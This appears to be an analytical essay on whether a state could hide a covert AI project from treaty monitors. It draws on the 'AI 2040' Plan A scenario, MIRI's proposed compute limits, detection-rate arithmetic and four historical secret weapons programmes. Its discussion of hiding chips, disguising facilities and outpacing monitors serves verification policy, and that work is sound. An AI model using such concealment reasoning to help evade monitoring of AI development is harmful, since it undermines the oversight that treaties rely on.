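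An insider who is confident that the secret will hold should bet on "no". If the event has happened but has only a 5% chance of becoming public in time, a "yes" token is worth 5 cents, and the insider can profit by selling at 18.8 cents. Selling lowers the price, which may lead outsiders to think the event is less likely even though it has already happened. Markets are therefore better at revealing a product launch that a company is about to announce than a military programme that a state intends to hide.

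Trading can also change whether a secret comes out. Someone who bought 10,000 "yes" tokens at 18.8 cents would pay $1,880 and receive $10,000 if the market resolved "yes", which gives them equally good reason to leak a real document or to forge one. If forgeries raised the chance of a false "yes" from 2% to 10%, the share of "yes" resolutions that were correct would fall from 96% to 82%.

Outsiders then have to interpret price movements without knowing who is behind them. Suppose the price jumps without explanation in 10% of cases where the event has happened and, because of rumours or manipulation, in 2% of cases where it hasn't. A jump would raise the probability that the event has happened from 60% to 88%. If the price didn't jump, the probability would fall only to 58%.

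## Could a state hide a large AI project from treaty monitors?

A state that signed an AI treaty could almost certainly hide some computing power, since a rack of chips fits in a basement. The risk to the other signatories depends on how much it could hide, how long it could keep it hidden, and how long a hidden project would need to gain a decisive advantage.

### China's covert project in Plan A

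The most detailed public estimate is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to control AI chips jointly. They delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until 2040. In one branch of the scenario, China cheats by running a secret project under a hydroelectric dam.

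In a supplement on covert projects, the forecasters assume that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the Chinese and US governments both act competently. Under these assumptions, they expect China to obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that most AI chips are in data centres that need a power plant's worth of electricity, and that monitors could trace most of the others through the chipmakers' customer records. The two countries would then move the chips they had found to licensed sites, where each could audit the other, and put inspectors in the chip factories. After that, a covert project would have only the chips it had already hidden.

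Alexander writes that monitors could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% hidden. This estimate is fairly cautious because 1.5% is roughly the top of the supplement's 80% interval for the hidden share, but such an interval normally leaves a 10% chance that the share is larger.

The scenario's world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The scenario's project has about 500,000, which would need about 650 megawatts at Scher and Thiergart's rate for H100s, though chips made in 2028 should use much less electricity for the same work. A large dam could supply 650 megawatts without the grid.

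Chip smuggling offers a rough check on Plan A's range. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's computing power, more than double the top of Plan A's range. By 2029 the same chips would be only 0.3% of the scenario's total, because the world's stock is growing fast. Plan A's range therefore looks plausible, but only if the United States enforces the rules much better than it has enforced its export controls.

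In the scenario, about half the world's computing power goes to AI research and development, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth as much computing power as everyone else's research. Alexander reports the forecasters' estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The AI Futures Project gives it a less than 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough.

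That figure depends on a project both staying hidden and moving fast enough, so it doesn't mean that monitors would probably find the project. A project with a 40% chance of staying hidden and a 20% chance of moving fast enough would succeed only 8% of the time. One forecaster does expect monitors to find a project of this size, partly because reliable lie detectors and better verification may exist by 2040, but is less sure that monitors would find it without such inventions. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects and list the subject among those that most need further research.

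### How long the secret has to last

Monitors can keep looking year after year. If they have a probability *h* of detecting a project in any one year, and each year's chance is independent of the others, the probability that the project is still hidden after *t* years is

(1 − *h*)ᵗ.

| Yearly chance of detection | Still hidden after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
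| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% |

If a hidden project needs ten years, monitors could limit its chance of going undetected that long to 10% with a yearly detection rate of 21%. If it needs only three years, they would need a rate of 54%. A treaty that slows hidden projects therefore makes the monitors' job much easier.

The table assumes that all projects are equally well hidden. If half of them faced a 10% yearly chance of detection and the other half 30%, 19% would stay hidden for ten years, compared with 11% if every project faced the average chance of 20%. Nearly all of those still hidden would be the more careful projects, with the 10% chance. Monitors who had quickly caught several careless projects would therefore overestimate their chance of finding the rest.

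### What better algorithms do to the timetable

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites research which found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a project with a fixed number of chips could do three times as much each year. If it started with 1/200 of the world's research computing, it would need about five years to match what everyone else could do at the start, because 3⁵ is 243.

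| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Years to match the rest of the world's starting point | Chance of staying hidden that long at 10% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.8 | 60% | 18% |
| 2 times | 7.6 | 45% | 7% |
| 1.5 times | 13.1 | 25% | 1% |

This simple calculation suggests that the estimate of more than a decade depends heavily on slowing algorithmic progress. Reaching the world's 2029 level in 2034 wouldn't put China ahead, because the monitored projects would have advanced too. But if the fear is that anyone might build a dangerous system, the absolute level matters, and a hidden project could reach a dangerous level while still far behind the monitored ones.

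Plan A would let the world's computing power grow while holding algorithms back, because a covert project can copy an idea but not a chip. This is in tension with its requirement that companies make their AI research public. The forecasters concede that a breakthrough would go straight to any covert project. They would steer companies towards improvements that are harder to copy, such as huge libraries of training exercises or software designed for particular hardware.

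Readers of *AI 2040* argued about whether secrecy would work better. One wanted to restrict what AI researchers may publish and have the US and China permanently station officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other noticing. The first reader agreed that this would be very bad but thought the delay was still worth having. One of the scenario's authors saw some benefit in tighter restrictions but worried that they would leave the public less able to judge the risks.

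### What MIRI expects its treaty to catch

In Alexander's account, Plan A allows AI to advance to the level of top human experts before a pause. MIRI's proposed treaty would stop AI development much earlier. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took, and require approval for those above 10²². Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

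A state with hidden chips could easily break these limits. One MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the monitors. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 would need just over two days and 500,000 a little more than an hour.

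MIRI therefore argues that a covert project couldn't get large enough to build superintelligence, even if it could break the rules. That is a reasonable hope, but MIRI acknowledges in its proposal that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so it sets the thresholds low.

Treaty members would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, compulsory reports, power monitoring, intelligence, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. MIRI doesn't want to rely on voluntary declarations, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors can track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins.

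This makes the time before a treaty especially dangerous. MIRI proposes introducing its agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building measures. Governments might accept a staged agreement more easily, but it could also give a state much longer than Plan A's single year to set chips aside.

Hidden chips would wear out, and a state could not easily replace them. If a tenth failed every year, a project that began with 500,000 chips would have about 295,000 after five years. These losses would limit the project much less than they seem to, because algorithms improving at the historical rate would make each remaining chip 243 times as useful over those five years.

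Limits on chips alone would not stop that progress, since researchers tested about two-thirds of recent AI innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. MIRI has proposed banning such research. To enforce the ban, monitors would check that larger training runs used only approved methods and treat any unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research. A covert project could still test new ideas on hidden chips.

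Monitors would also watch people. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. One of its researchers guesses that without the top 500, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. Checking that 500 people haven't gone to work in a secret laboratory seems manageable, but these checks will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research themselves. MIRI gives this as a reason to act soon.

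Some of these methods need much more work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with research limits, including a group aimed at covert projects, but ranks them only by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. Monitors might also run a supervised project to learn how fast a hidden one with the same number of chips could progress. A MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about this, since the supervised project could move closer to the technology the treaty is supposed to prevent.

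### Four secret weapons programmes

States have hidden large weapons programmes before. Each period below runs from a programme's approximate start until another government or international inspectors had solid evidence of it.

| Programme | Time hidden | Who knew first | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 16 years, 1973–1989 | Britain | A senior scientist defected |
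| Iraq's nuclear weapons programme | About 10 years, 1981–1991 | The United States and UN inspectors | Defeat in the Gulf War, a defector and inspections |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2 years, 2000–2002 | Reportedly American intelligence | An exiled opposition group announced it |
| Syria's nuclear reactor | About 6 years, 2001–2007 | Israel | Photographs from inside the building |

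The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. According to *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999), the Soviet Union didn't believe the United States would give up such weapons, and regarded the agreement as worthless. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front.

The Soviet biological weapons programme remained secret even after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments lacked a clear picture of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

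Iraq began its secret enrichment programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that international inspectors visited regularly. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that the inspection system largely missed the programme until 1991. An Iraqi engineer then described it to the Americans, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment away from a site they had come to search.

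Inspectors also visited Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, without recognising what it was. Iraq told them the plant made chicken feed and an insecticide, and showed them professionally made products. According to the Middle East Policy Council, the inspectors took four more years to discover that Al Hakam had been mass-producing anthrax since 1989.

Iran's exiled opposition revealed Natanz in August 2002, before the plant had enriched any uranium. Iran argued that it hadn't yet been obliged to declare the site. But Iran had kept its wider enrichment programme secret since 1985, and that secrecy ended after about 17 years because the opposition exposed this one plant, which had been hidden for two years.

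Syria disguised its reactor with extra walls and a false roof. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was. In early 2007 Israel obtained photographs of the inside, and that September it bombed the site.

### How far the past carries over

The four programmes went undiscovered for a combined total of about 34 years. That is one discovery for every 8.5 years, or a discovery rate of about 12% a year. At that rate, a project has a 53% chance of staying hidden for five years. Counting Iran's programme from 1985 instead lowers the rate to 8% and raises the chance to 66%. The list omits programmes that were never discovered, and including them would lower the rate further.

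Four cases can't establish a detection rate for AI projects, but they make a 30% yearly chance of detection look optimistic unless monitoring is much better than it was then. War on the Rocks reports that Western intelligence agencies also failed to identify smaller biological weapons programmes in Rhodesia, South Africa and Chile.

However, a programme could stay hidden and still fail. Three of the four programmes lasted more than five years, yet Iraq had no bomb after ten years, and Israel destroyed Syria's reactor before it started up. Only the Soviet programme produced weapons in quantity while it was secret. This supports the AI Futures Project's decision to treat concealment and progress separately.

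Like Natanz, a large AI project needs a big building, a lot of electricity and equipment that few companies make. Monitors can search for all of these, and commercial satellites are far better than they were in 2002. But if the state hid its project inside a declared data centre, the problem would be more like Al Hakam. Inspectors would be in the right building but would have to work out whether someone was lying about what it did.

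People revealed several of the old secret programmes, or supplied the decisive evidence. The US National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) examines how large a stockpile could go undetected, and concludes that the surest way to find a hidden stockpile is through someone who knows about it. Even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. Scher and Thiergart think that monitors of an AI treaty could begin using spies, interviews and whistleblowers within a year.

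Small groups are less likely to leak, but the Soviet case shows that even a huge group may not leak in time. People in the Soviet programme knew only parts of it and could rarely leave the country.

Past cases also suggest that rival governments often learn about secret projects before the public does. The National Academies point out that the Soviet Union learned the outlines of America's atomic bomb project, and many technical details, while it was still secret. A forecaster who counts only public exposures will therefore underestimate what a treaty partner can find. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing, so the country doesn't depend on another state's cooperation.

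Allison and Herzog give a reason to expect monitors to be poor at detection at first. Detection has tended to improve in jumps after a failure, as when the discovery of Iraq's programme led to an overhaul of nuclear inspections. Tools that help a state build weapons improve more steadily, because companies develop them for ordinary customers. Their model scores the ability to detect nuclear programmes at 50 and the ability to evade detection at 20, then simulates how AI might close the gap. Those scores are assumptions chosen to explore the problem, so they can't be used to predict when evasion will outpace detection. But monitors of an AI treaty would start without the decades of failures that improved nuclear inspections.

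### From suspicion to action

Detection helps only if officials believe the evidence. The AI Futures Project estimates what China could hide without *unambiguous* evidence reaching the United States. The United States might still receive a great deal of ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained power line, a missing shipment or a vague tip from an informant, all of which could have innocent explanations.

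Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a rival has a covert project. They then receive a report that is 20 times as likely to appear if the project exists as if it doesn't. Although that is strong evidence, it raises the probability only to 51%. A second report of the same quality would raise it to 95% if it came from an independent source. If it came from the same informant, the officials could repeat the mistake that American agencies made over Iraq in 2002.

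Syria's reactor shows how much evidence a government may want before it acts. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because nobody had found the plant needed to extract plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it, and Israel bombed it alone.

Under Plan A, the United States and China could each destroy the other's newest AI computers, which is supposed to deter both from cheating. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, compares this with nuclear deterrence and argues that cheating would be harder to detect. Radar can show whether a rival has launched its missiles, but a dangerous AI project gives no comparable signal, so leaders would have to rely on experts who often disagree.

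The critic also objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before the two sides start destroying computers. In the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents threaten and shout at each other until they compromise. One of the authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better proposal. The author thinks open research and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement even without more structure. That may be true, but a government that expects every accusation to become a crisis has a strong reason to explain away weak evidence.

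Even clear evidence may bring no penalty. After Pasechnik's defection, President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied that the programme existed. Russia did not admit to breaking the treaty until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Iran faced its first UN sanctions over enrichment in December 2006, more than four years after Natanz was exposed, and kept enriching.

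If only half of detections led anyone to stop the project, a 30% yearly chance of detection would mean a 15% yearly chance of the project being stopped. The chance that it was still running after five years would be 44%, compared with 17% if every detection stopped it.

MIRI expects governments to act more forcefully if they believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. The treaty it proposes would allow them to move from diplomacy and sanctions to sabotaging or destroying a project. That threat might well deter a state that expected it to be carried out. But leaders who shared MIRI's fears would have less reason to cheat, so the states most likely to cheat are those whose leaders think the danger is exaggerated.

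The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project wouldn't be worth attempting if its chance of success were below 10%. A commenter on the project's blog answered that China might gain from signing the deal and cheating even if its covert project failed, because the deal would slow the United States down. A low chance of success also may not deter a government that cares only about the average outcome. For that government, an 8% chance is worth taking if success would bring 50 times what it would lose by getting caught. To deter cheating, the penalty has to be large and believable as well as likely.

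A government that detects a violation may also decide to say nothing, to protect its informant or to keep negotiations going. Britain and the United States raised Biopreparat with Moscow in private long before the public learned the details. If no government reports a violation of an AI treaty, outsiders therefore might not be able to tell whether nobody is cheating, nobody has noticed, or somebody has noticed and is still deciding what to do.
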